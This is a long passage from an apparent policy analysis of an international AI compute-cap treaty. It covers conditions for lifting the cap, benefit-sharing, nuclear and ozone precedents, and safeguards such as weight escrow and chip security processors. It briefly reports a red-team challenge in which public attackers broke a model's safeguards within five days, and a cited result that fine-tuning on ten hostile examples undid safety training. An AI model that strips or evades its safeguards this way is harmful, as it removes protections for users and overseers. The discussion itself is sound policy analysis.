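| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness, for example as judged by experts | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
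| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

The simplest option is a fixed term with a vote on renewal at the end. But companies expecting the cap to lapse would spend the final months preparing for much larger training runs, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know exactly when to lobby.

Expert consensus is more accurate, but governments would have to decide what to ask the experts. A council could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments that worry more about unemployment, or that tolerate more risk than the council, would feel overruled. The council could instead judge whether narrower problems have been solved, as mathematicians do for the Millennium Prize Problems. One such problem might be to build a capable model that never produces harmful output under attack, or one whose outputs researchers can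 fully explain.

Even a narrow test can give a false pass. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a later challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, it would have loosened the cap too soon.

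Counting incidents has different flaws. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately, and a few years without incidents under the cap are weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Finke recommends combining several of these options. The cap would run for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Finke models the plan on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research and left binding limits to a later agreement, but puts the limits first because AI is advancing much faster than ozone loss did.

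A party could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. This is short, since only 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had a notice period of four months or less. Finke chose it by imagining a country outside the agreement that had been far behind but then acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data center took about four months, and Finke wants the signatories to have time to stay ahead. Brazil's government might notice that the extraordinary event in this example is a country like Brazil catching up.

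For a state that is behind, the design is still a clear improvement on Article VI. Extending the cap requires the signatories to agree, so a deadlock would presumably end it, and each signatory would have leverage. But the signatories in Finke's example are the NATO countries and China, so India, Brazil and Indonesia would have to join before they had that leverage. Finke also suggests that agreement among only some signatories might be enough, in which case the others would lose it.

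An end date can also fail to help the states that ask for it, because the leaders would have more chips and could move first when a halt ended. A state that is behind gains from the date only if it has used the halt to acquire chips and skills, so it would want the other terms as well.

### Who would decide when to lift the MIRI halt

Scher and colleagues at MIRI are more demanding about safety and much vaguer about timing. They suggest four conditions for lifting their halt:

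- a field of research on aligning AI with human intentions that has succeeded for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a cautious global AI project under international monitoring.

World leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues describe the details as open to debate.

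By Finke's tests, these conditions are probably accurate but difficult to verify. Nobody has defined how many years of success are enough, or whose agreement makes a consensus. Finke also points out that if the fourth condition required a particular country to join the global project, that country could keep the halt in force by refusing.

Under the draft, an American-Chinese Executive Council makes the decisions. The agreement has no end date, and the council can amend it only by consensus. The council may invite other governments to its debates, but they can't vote. All parties can attend the review conferences, as they can under the NPT. These conferences take place every three years, but the parties can't force a change there. The head of the technical body can adjust the compute thresholds in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

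Under Finke's plan, a deadlock would therefore probably end the cap, while under MIRI's it would prolong the halt. Scher and colleagues want the rules to withstand short-term pressure, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, lifting the halt too early would be far worse than lifting it too late. But a government outside the council could not tell whether the two members thought AI was still unsafe or simply preferred the status quo.

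Negotiators could reduce that suspicion by separating the technical judgment from the political one. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule. Its binding rules would cover only systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that were also well beyond the previous state of the art, so they would not apply to national models like Switzerland's Apertus. A treaty with a lower limit could use the same panel. If the panel found that the conditions had been met, the halt could end unless the council voted to keep it. The leaders would still make the final decision, but they would have to publicly defend keeping the halt.

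### Access to models and guaranteed compute

Stauffacher, who writes for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, thinks most nations will reject any binding limit that looks like the leaders "pulling up the ladder behind them". He wants the agreement that sets the limits to also provide early, funded access, because many developing countries feel that the NPT fell short of its promise of peaceful nuclear technology.

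Access to existing models is probably the cheapest thing leading states can offer, because training is the expensive part and under a cap the best permitted models would already exist. Serving another customer uses chips and electricity, but a model that answers questions for Kenyan doctors can be worth much more to Kenya than it costs the supplier to run. Leading states might give up some income by subsidizing prices, and they would also give up leverage if they promised not to cut anyone off.

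American strategists have their own reasons to offer access. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advised Washington to support useful AI applications abroad to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute" and make the United States a more attractive partner. If that worked, fewer governments would hedge. But CNAS also called for safeguards to ensure that Saudi Arabia and the UAE did not overtake the American lead in AI compute, so it would use access to preserve the hierarchy. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* objects to this kind of dependence and calls for access that does not rely too heavily on American or Chinese control.

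In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) respond to that worry by asking the G7, a group of rich democracies, for enforceable guarantees of lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms. China is not a G7 member, so a country that relied on Chinese models would need a separate guarantee from China.

Guaranteed compute would cost little under a low cap. A thousand H100s could complete a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, so a thousand chips for each of 100 countries would cost $3.1 billion, not counting buildings and power. Those 100,000 chips would be about 0.2% of the world's AI compute, and each country could then train the largest model the treaty allowed. Under Waslekar's far higher ceiling, the same promise would take more chips than any leading state is likely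 to give away.

A guarantee of a thousand chips would satisfy a government that wanted to train its own language model, but not one that wanted AI throughout its economy, because a thousand chips can't run AI services for a country of 200 million people. Once a cap restricts training, most of the demand for chips will come from running models, so a useful guarantee would have to cover that too. States that are behind would then be competing with American and Chinese companies for the same chips.

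### What the benefit-sharing proposals offer

The most practical list of terms comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities. The initiative held a workshop in September 2025 to find specific mechanisms and published several of them before the New Delhi summit.

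The largest proposal is a public AI infrastructure modeled on India's digital payments system. Countries would share basic models, multilingual data and software interfaces, and adapt them for their own schools, clinics and farms. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), India's National Supercomputing Mission could host the first hub. The hub would give partner countries credits for computing time and train their officials and developers. The plan also calls for coalitions of countries that share a need, such as computing power or skills, instead of the usual North-South groupings.

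Another of its ideas is a patent pool, in which owners license a group of patents together on common terms. Pools have widened access to lifesaving medicines, but they would do less for AI. A manufacturer with the right to copy a drug can usually work out how to make it, whereas the leading AI companies protect their best methods mostly by keeping them secret. A license to use a published technique doesn't include a model's weights or the experience of the people who trained it.

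These proposals address the grievance about lost growth well and partly address the one about dependence. They were not designed to compensate anyone for a compute cap, and a government that accepted all of them would still have no say in when the cap ended.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), written by a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, offers something closer to a complete bargain. Its name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to promote civilian nuclear technology while containing nuclear weapons. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and denying outsiders the means to build dangerous ones.

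The three commitments support one another. Benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting it. The United States and its allies could enforce the package because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

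O'Keefe proposes that countries could choose among subsidized access to models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what would attract them, and he warns that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. This flexibility is sensible, since India already has a large public computing facility and might prefer research partnerships, while a poor country without reliable electricity might prefer money. The most attractive benefits are also the riskiest to give, because compute and model weights would remain useful to a country even after it broke the agreement.

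*Chips for Peace* regulates the most dangerous systems instead of capping everyone's training, so states that are behind would give up less under it than under the MIRI draft. A stricter agreement could borrow its structure but would need to offer larger benefits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a related plan in which an international organization certifies countries that meet its safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Governments would then join for access to certified countries' markets as well as for the benefits.

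### A shared laboratory and payments

Cheap access to a chatbot would not fully compensate scientists in countries that are behind for a cap, because they could use the best models but never learn to build one. In his Founding Fuel essay, Waslekar proposes a Global AI Accelerator, a neutral laboratory under international governance that would work on science, health, climate and complex systems. He compares it to ITER, the fusion reactor that the EU, the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia are building together in France. Three regional centers, in India, Brazil and South Africa, would train people from across the developing world.

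The centers would be easier to set up than the laboratory, since they need teachers and modest computing facilities. Waslekar gives no budget for the laboratory and does not say how members would vote or whether it could train above the cap that binds everyone else. The last omission matters most because, while a laboratory below the cap would be a useful research institute, members of the only one allowed above it would share control of the most capable AI in the world. A seat on its board could then be worth more than any payment.

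A laboratory with that privilege would also require the leading states to give up the most. They would have to bring in their best researchers and reveal methods that their companies have spent billions of dollars developing. Finke adds that such a project could grow powerful relative to any single member state, which gives governments a reason not to create it.

Payments avoid these problems because cash can't train a model by itself. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* mentions a global fund or an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Countries that are behind would then profit from the companies that the cap keeps ahead. But dividends from companies under a cap may be smaller than their owners now expect, so the payments could shrink just when the cap was doing the most harm. A fixed contribution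 from the leading governments would be steadier, though legislatures would have to approve it every year.

Sharing technology can also encourage the race it is meant to calm. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which technology from the leader brings a lagging state close enough to think it could win. A well-enforced cap removes most of that danger, since nobody may race while it lasts. The danger returns as the end date approaches, so leaders have a reason to offer payments and access rather than chips and know-how.

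### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for such a bargain is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Rich countries had released most of the CFCs already in the atmosphere, while poor countries were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. An equal limit would have frozen that difference.

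The protocol therefore gave developing countries ten more years to comply, during which they could increase their use as long as it stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person each year. The eventual deadlines for ending CFC production were 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones, so the gap grew from ten years to 14.

The delay wasn't enough for China and India, which stayed out. Together they had 37% of the world's population, and if each household there had bought a refrigerator that used CFCs, the rich countries' cuts would have achieved much less. Both governments wanted money for the transition and access to the new chemicals Western companies were developing. The president opened the London meeting in June 1990 by naming finance and technology for developing countries as a major task, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

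Technology was harder to agree on. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, clashed with the United States and other industrial countries over how poorer countries would acquire the substitutes, because chemical companies were investing millions of dollars in them and did not want to give them away. In August she told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's Parliament, that rich and developing countries had disagreed over technology transfer and how to pay for it (Rajya Sabha 1990). The compromise made developing countries' obligations depend on whether the promised money and technology arrived. That condition goes further than anything in the NPT, which binds states without nuclear weapons whether or not the nuclear powers disarm.

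The meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of changing to safer chemicals. Governments agreed on $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if other countries, mainly China and India, joined. The United States was to pay a quarter. China announced during the meeting that it intended to join, and Gandhi said a day later that she would urge her government to do the same, the Los Angeles Times reported in *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

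The Multilateral Fund has lasted. It lists a budget for every three-year period since 1991, most of them between $450 million and $600 million. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million, but UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that about $429 million of it came from contributions due in the previous period and other sources. The budgets add up to $6.2 billion, but that total counts some money twice. A better measure is the $4.5 billion that the fund had allocated to developing countries by June 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that the parties approved another $695 million at their 2026 meeting in Kigali.

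The money did not always come on time. Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reported from the 1992 meeting in Copenhagen that France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their first payments. Ten years after the protocol, the Indian magazine's *Widening the gap* still complained that the agreement had not dealt adequately with technology transfer. Developing countries nevertheless stayed in and phased out CFCs.

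Voting rules from the ozone agreement could help with the sixth grievance. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the agreement's fund. If the parties cannot reach consensus on tightening limits for chemicals already covered, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing ones. An AI treaty could require the same for changes to its compute thresholds. The United States and China might refuse to let their own group outvote them, but they could keep individual vetoes over loosening the cap and still give states that are behind a collective veto over tightening it.

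### Why the ozone bargain was easier

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, notes that the protocol's success can be attributed to negotiations between rich and developing countries, but rejects it as a model for other environmental treaties. The protocol would be even harder to copy for AI.

Most importantly, CFCs had substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, so the fund had to pay only for the switch. A country that gives up training a stronger model has no equivalent substitute. The ozone deal was also cheap. The fund allocated $4.5 billion over 35 years. Five American technology companies are investing more than $700 billion this year, a rate at which they spend $4.5 billion in less than two and a half days.

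China and India could bargain hard over the Montreal Protocol in 1990 because they could undermine it by making CFCs in ordinary factories. Very few countries can credibly threaten to build a superintelligence. The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage through the chip industry, and India has some through its market and engineers, but most states that are behind could threaten little more than poor cooperation.

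Governments also agreed much more about the danger of ozone loss than they do about the danger of AI. By 1990 scientists had measured a growing hole in the ozone layer and traced it to particular chemicals. No country's military rank depended on those chemicals. The companies that made them risked losing profits by sharing their substitutes, but could also earn money by selling them. The leaders in AI might arm a rival by sharing their best models.

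The ozone agreement also differs in who had to stop first. The countries that had caused most of the problem made the first cuts, and the others got ten more years. An AI version would make the leaders stop at once but let everyone else keep training until they reached the leaders' present level. Waslekar's high ceiling works somewhat like this, while MIRI's low one does the reverse. If the leaders' models are safe enough to keep running, a follower can reasonably ask why it may not train an equally capable one. Scher and colleagues would reply that methods keep improving, so a new training run of the same size could produce a stronger and more dangerous model than the first run did.

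### How much an offer would have to be worth

These terms cover different things, but a government has to add up their value before it signs. Suppose a cap would make a country a have-not and cost it $200 billion compared with a world without a cap, but would also bring safety that the country values at $60 billion. Without other benefits, signing would leave it $140 billion worse off, so the benefits on offer must be worth at least that much to it.

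That is enough only if the benefits are certain to arrive. If the government thinks the leaders have a 50% chance of keeping the promise, a promised dollar is worth 50 cents, and the offer has to be $280 billion. In general:

promise needed = (loss from the cap − value of its safety) ÷ chance that the promise is kept

| Change to the example | Promise needed |
|---|---|
| None | $280 billion |
| The leaders are certain to keep the promise | $140 billion |
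| The chance of keeping it is 25% | $560 billion |
| The government sees no danger in AI, so the safety is worth nothing to it | $400 billion |
| The safety is worth $150 billion | $100 billion |
| The cap is certain to end after 5 years instead of 20 | $70 billion |

The last row assumes that the loss and the safety both build up evenly over 20 years. A five-year cap costs the country $50 billion and brings it $15 billion in safety, leaving $35 billion to make up, or $70 billion at a 50% chance. A credible end date would therefore cut the price of this country's consent by three quarters. If the government thought the end date had only an even chance of holding, the price would be $175 billion.

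Persuasion can also lower the price. If a government came to share the leaders' fear of AI and valued the cap's safety benefits at $150 billion instead of $60 billion, it would ask for $180 billion less. The leaders might therefore gain more by showing other governments their evidence of danger than by offering some of the larger benefits.

On the benefits side, the value to the recipient is what matters. If twenty countries were each in the same position as the one in the example, they would need benefits worth $2.8 trillion over 20 years, or $140 billion a year, even with perfect trust. Taxpayers in the leading countries would probably not send that much cash abroad. But if access to models is worth five times what it costs to provide, leaders could deliver half of the total for $14 billion a year. The other half would still cost $70 billion a year in cash, so a realistic offer would rely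 first on access and an end date, and use payments to fill the gap.

The example assumes that the country can stop the cap by refusing to sign. Suppose instead that the cap would go ahead without it and bring the same safety, but a ban on chip sales to outsiders would cost it another $50 billion. The country would then be $50 billion worse off staying out than joining, so it would sign even if offered no benefits. The MIRI draft relies on this pressure. It could win many signatures while offering little in return, but resentful governments would make poor partners in enforcing the cap.

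## Whether promised benefits would be reliable and safe to give

A state that accepts a cap in return for benefits usually has to cancel a training run or close a national laboratory first, then receives the benefits over the following years. The supplier can stop delivering once the state has lost its alternative, which is the withdrawal problem. The supplier also faces a leakage problem, because chips, model weights and trained engineers stay useful to a state that later decides to break the limit.

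Suppose foreign models bring a country $10 billion a year and a national model would bring it $4 billion. If the supplier cuts the country off while the national model still works, the country loses $6 billion a year. If the country has scrapped its model and needs three years to rebuild it, it loses $10 billion a year, which adds up to $12 billion more over the three years than if it had kept the model. At a 25% chance of a cut-off, keeping the national model is worth $3 billion as insurance alone. A government might therefore accept the benefits and quietly keep its program too.

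Benefits that are safe to give are often unreliable for the recipient. Access over the internet carries little risk of leaks, but the supplier can end it within hours. Downloaded weights are the most reliable benefit and the least safe. Chips fall in between, and the danger depends on how many a state gets. The thousand H100s per country considered earlier would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the MIRI ceiling, and almost eight years for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s could finish the larger run in about 290 days.

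### Article IV and the supply rules after 1974

The benefit-sharing provision of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV, promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing areas. The text published by UNODA sets no quantities, prices or dates and imposes no penalty on a supplier that stops.

Until 1971 the United States supplied about 90% of the reactors in the Western world and dominated the market for their fuel, low-enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act* (Squassoni 2008) describes how Washington priced the fuel below cost and discouraged foreign enrichment plants. In June 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission found it could not meet demand. It stopped taking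 orders, made some existing contracts conditional and reportedly returned customers' checks. A reorganization the next year stopped fuel exports for nine months.

Brazil promptly signed a contract with West Germany for a complete fuel cycle. European governments had already founded two enrichment ventures, URENCO and Eurodif, and now had proof that they needed them. Europe's wish for an alternative to American fuel had helped create URENCO's centrifuge technology, which then leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer employed by one of URENCO's Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home in the 1970s, and Pakistan based its enrichment program on them.

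India's 1974 nuclear test persuaded the main nuclear exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the Wilson Center, French diplomats did not want to be accused of joining other suppliers to "gang up" on countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and even on some members. The group published common rules in 1978 that called for particular caution in exporting sensitive technology. It tightened them in 1992, after Iraq, a treaty member, had bought industrial equipment not covered by export controls for a secret weapons program. From then on, a state without recognized nuclear weapons could buy reactors or fuel only if it had full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities.

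In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2000), a paper the IAEA circulated on their behalf, the suppliers wrote that they had refused few treaty members and that almost all rejected applications involved states with uninspected nuclear programs. They were judging themselves, and their count leaves out deals that nobody proposed because refusal was certain. Still, members that wanted power reactors could usually buy them, while those that wanted to make their own fuel got much less than Article IV seemed to offer.

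The clearest case of a cut-off is India, which never joined. A 1963 agreement had promised American fuel for its reactors at Tarapur, but in 1980 the United States stopped deliveries because India would not accept full-scope safeguards, which a 1978 American law required. France, then China and later Russia supplied fuel instead, Squassoni notes, so the reactors never ran out. India ran short of uranium only after the suppliers adopted their common rule in 1992, and it had to operate some reactors far below capacity. Competition among suppliers had protected India when one of them changed its policy, but not once they all adopted the same one. A compute cap needs the suppliers to act together, so it would remove much of that protection.

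### India's exemption and the value of joining

In 2008 the suppliers waived the 1992 rule for India in return for nonproliferation commitments it had made to the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Can India Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015). India kept its weapons and opened only its designated civilian facilities to inspection.

The Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* presents the deal as a way to give India roughly the same rights and responsibilities as treaty members without making it sign. A Carnegie Endowment analysis published days after the decision objected that India got many of the treaty's rights and none of its responsibilities. That slightly overstates the case, since India accepted some inspections and promised to continue its moratorium on tests. But Brazil and Argentina had accepted inspections of everything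 and given up the option of a bomb to get similar access to nuclear trade.

Exclusion from that trade had been one of the main penalties for staying outside the treaty. Once India was exempt, the promise of trade was a weaker reason to join, at least for a country with a large market and support in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011) reports that nuclear policy specialists widely believe the exemption undermined the regime's credibility. An effect on behavior is harder to find. No member left the treaty over the exemption, and Pakistan did not get one. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the suppliers have also refused to admit India to their own group because it is outside the treaty.

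Only a large state could expect terms like India's, but large states are the ones a compute cap most needs to include. If the leaders later gave a big holdout the chips they had reserved for signatories, governments that had signed early would look foolish. The UAE guarded against a similar problem in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, which lets it ask for new terms if Washington gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. A cap treaty could include the same clause.

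The Nuclear Suppliers Group left the conditions for ending trade with India vague. The Japan Times' *Worrisome NSG agreement* (2008) quotes Japan's position that if India tested again, "the logical consequence is to terminate trade." Most other members said the same in separate statements, but the group could not agree publicly on an automatic cut-off. India, which remembered Tarapur, got Washington to promise that it would help build a fuel reserve, help with an IAEA supply agreement, and find other suppliers if American deliveries stopped.

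### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

An international reserve is another answer to the withdrawal problem. The IAEA's board approved a bank of low-enriched uranium in December 2010, and donors contributed about $150 million. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019) reports that the first fuel reached the site in October 2019 and the last arrived in December.

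The bank holds 90 tons of low-enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large reactor. According to the EEAS's *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational*, it serves countries that lose their supply in exceptional circumstances and can't replace it on the market, from another government or by any other means. The nonprofit NTI (2019), which helped fund the bank, said it would spare countries the cost of enrichment plants. But The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody has ever asked for the fuel, according to the plant that hosts the bank. This might mean only that the commercial market works, and the bank could still be valuable as insurance.

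Few states renounced enrichment because of the bank, which does not require them to and which the IAEA describes as consistent with its members' existing rights. Squassoni notes that almost all proposals for fuel guarantees came from supplier states, so other governments could easily see them as an attempt to create a new class of have-nots. A single reactor load also can't protect a country with ten reactors against a long embargo. Iran bought into Eurodif in the 1970s but never received enriched uranium from it, which gave Iranian officials an argument against relying on foreign plants.

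The UAE agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing, mainly for economic reasons, and Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, describes a similar American agreement with Taiwan. Both governments depended heavily on the United States in other ways. Cleary was puzzled that the State Department seemed embarrassed by its success and disliked calling these terms a "gold standard". If a supplier hesitates to ask every customer for the same promise, each new customer has a reason to hold out.

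### Whether peaceful aid helped states build weapons

The nuclear record on leakage is less clear. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the most widely available form of nuclear aid, the IAEA's Technical Cooperation program, which supports work in fields such as cancer treatment and farming as well as nuclear fuel. They found that states that received help related to the fuel cycle were more likely to go on to pursue nuclear weapons.

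The finding is plausible, because the aid trains people to work with materials that a weapons program also needs. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the wish for weapons may explain some of the aid. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't fully account for a motive that officials hide.

Hymans (2011) had already argued the opposite in a study of Tito's Yugoslavia, that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. Foreign training, for example, could do this by helping the country's best scientists find jobs abroad.

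Miller later questioned this kind of result, though he studied nuclear power programs instead of IAEA aid and did not rerun Brown and Kaplow's study. He lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a reactor running or under construction started weapons programs at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for the rest. Those rates are based on only about four and eleven program starts, respectively, and dropping Iran alone makes the difference statistically negligible. After Miller accounts for wealth and industrial capacity, a power program raises the estimated odds of seeking a bomb by 40%, but this effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

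Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 factors that earlier studies had considered significant. Few helped much to explain which states sought nuclear weapons, and even fewer helped to predict it. This is a reason to doubt any single finding in the field, including Miller's. Brown and Kaplow's result is best read as a warning about help with making nuclear fuel, which is riskier than help with treating cancer. Help with training AI models is likewise riskier than help with using them.

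### Safeguards for AI benefits

Five safeguards could make AI benefits more reliable or safer to give. Only the first two are in wide use for AI.

| Safeguard | Protects against | Leaves open | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Refusal by one company or government | Refusal by all of them together | Yes, on the commercial market |
| Models and chips on the recipient's soil | Remote shutdown | Repairs, replacements and leakage | Yes for open weights and purchased chips, less often for closed models |
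| Weights in escrow | Permanent loss of a closed model | Theft, and disputes over release | Common for ordinary software, but no public treaty covers frontier models |
| Penalties for cutting off supply | Cut-offs used as pressure in other disputes | Cut-offs that the supplier thinks are worth the price | In commercial contracts, but in no public AI treaty |
| Hardware that enforces limits | Use of shared chips above the cap | Tampering, older chips and hidden controls | A proposal, though some components exist |

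Buying from several suppliers protects a country better when they decide independently. If two suppliers each have a 20% chance of cutting the country off, the chance of losing both is 4% if they decide independently, but 20% if one government decides for both. A Chinese and an American supplier therefore protect a customer better than two American ones. However, this can reduce safety, since suppliers that compete for customers may relax their conditions. Miller cites research in which competition among nuclear exporters set off a race to the bottom in export standards.

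**Models and chips on the recipient's soil.** A data center in Nairobi can keep running the model it holds after a dispute with the United States, at least until the chips wear out. But the data center's owner can also change the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The attack also worked on a closed model whose developer let customers fine-tune it. A supplier that hosts its own model can refuse to offer fine-tuning, but it loses that control once it hands over the weights. It could install encrypted weights that run only with a key, but if it can withhold the key, it can again shut the model off.

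A neutral party could hold a copy of a closed model's weights in escrow and release it if the supplier cut off service without an agreed cause. The escrow agent would have to be outside the supplier's jurisdiction, or an export order could block the release. Several countries could each hold part of the decryption key, so that a release required, say, three of five. Escrow resembles the fuel bank, except that a reactor uses up its fuel, while a released model can run indefinitely. Escrow would work better under a compute cap than without one, because the stored model would go out of date more slowly. The supplier's main worry would be that a release is irreversible, even if the dispute ended a week later.

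A supplier could deposit money that it would forfeit to the customer if it cut off supply. A $5 billion deposit might stop a government from threatening to cut off AI access to win a tariff dispute, but it probably wouldn't deter one that believed a cyberattack was imminent. The customer could instead threaten to withhold something in return. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance mentions scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and a large market as possible deterrents, but warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because the supplier will then look for alternatives.

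India's nuclear agreement with the United States lets it take "corrective measures" if fuel supplies stop. Squassoni takes this to mean withdrawing Indian-built reactors from inspection, a penalty that requires neither a court nor a deposit. A compute treaty could similarly lift the cap on a country for as long as a supplier withheld promised access. That would give the leading countries a reason to keep their promises, but a trade dispute could then end in a dangerous training run. Squassoni calls the nuclear precedent troubling for much the same reason. A safer version would suspend only the country's payment or hosting duties and leave the compute cap in force.

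*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had done or block it from breaking agreed rules. The leaders could then share chips that were useful for running models but could not join a training run above the cap.

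Governments would have to trust the processor first. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough, so rival countries might design a new one together and justify each design choice to one another. Alternatively, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed. That might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. If one bloc designed the processor alone, a hidden flaw might let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways, in which case a safeguard against leakage would have made the withdrawal problem worse.

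Factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, but with 100 devices the chance would fall to about 10%. Random checks are therefore fairly good at preventing a large secret training run but much worse at protecting a model's weights, because a thief might need only one compromised device. Millions of existing chips also lack the mechanism, and inspectors would have to register and track them separately.

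### Assured access in return for safety commitments

Participants in the Stanford and Carnegie workshop of June 2026 considered a bargain in which the United States would assure other countries access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. The organizers think cheaper models could meet many countries' economic, development and security goals. Those countries might still want the best models for a few demanding purposes, and the United States could ask for something in return for access to them.

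The organizers seriously doubt that other governments would believe the offer. Many no longer see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and the Fable 5 cut-off has added to their fear of American control. The organizers conclude that without trust, assurances matter less than what each side could do to the other. They also doubt that the US government has the capacity to run such a program. Its export and development banks are hard to use for this purpose, and any commitment would have to survive a change of administration. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon than an agency's promise, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties.

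The bargain looks most workable for countries that have something Washington wants, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy. The organizers could not say what leverage other states would have. A poor country with a small market could promise to follow safety rules, but it probably wasn't going to build a frontier model, so the promise would require little sacrifice and be of little value to Washington. Charities have begun to broker agreements between American AI companies and such countries for particular uses. Nobody knows whether these arrangements can grow beyond single projects.

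A worldwide cap would give these states slightly more to trade, because each country that signed would be one less place for a company to move its chips, and each government would have to let inspectors in. The cap would need the cooperation of countries that no supplier would court individually, so a common entitlement for all signatories makes more sense than separate deals. Countries could also pool their purchasing power to support an alternative to American and Chinese technology. The organizers expect this to be difficult, partly because Washington might see it as a threat and offer some members separate deals.

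### What open-weight models already provide

A provider cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded. Open-weight models also reduce the value of promised access to closed models. Suppose the best closed model would bring a country $100 billion in benefits over the life of a treaty and a free model would bring $80 billion. Assured access then adds only $20 billion, or $10 billion if the government thinks the promise has an even chance of holding. But a cut-off would also cost the country only $20 billion, so it could accept the promise at little risk.

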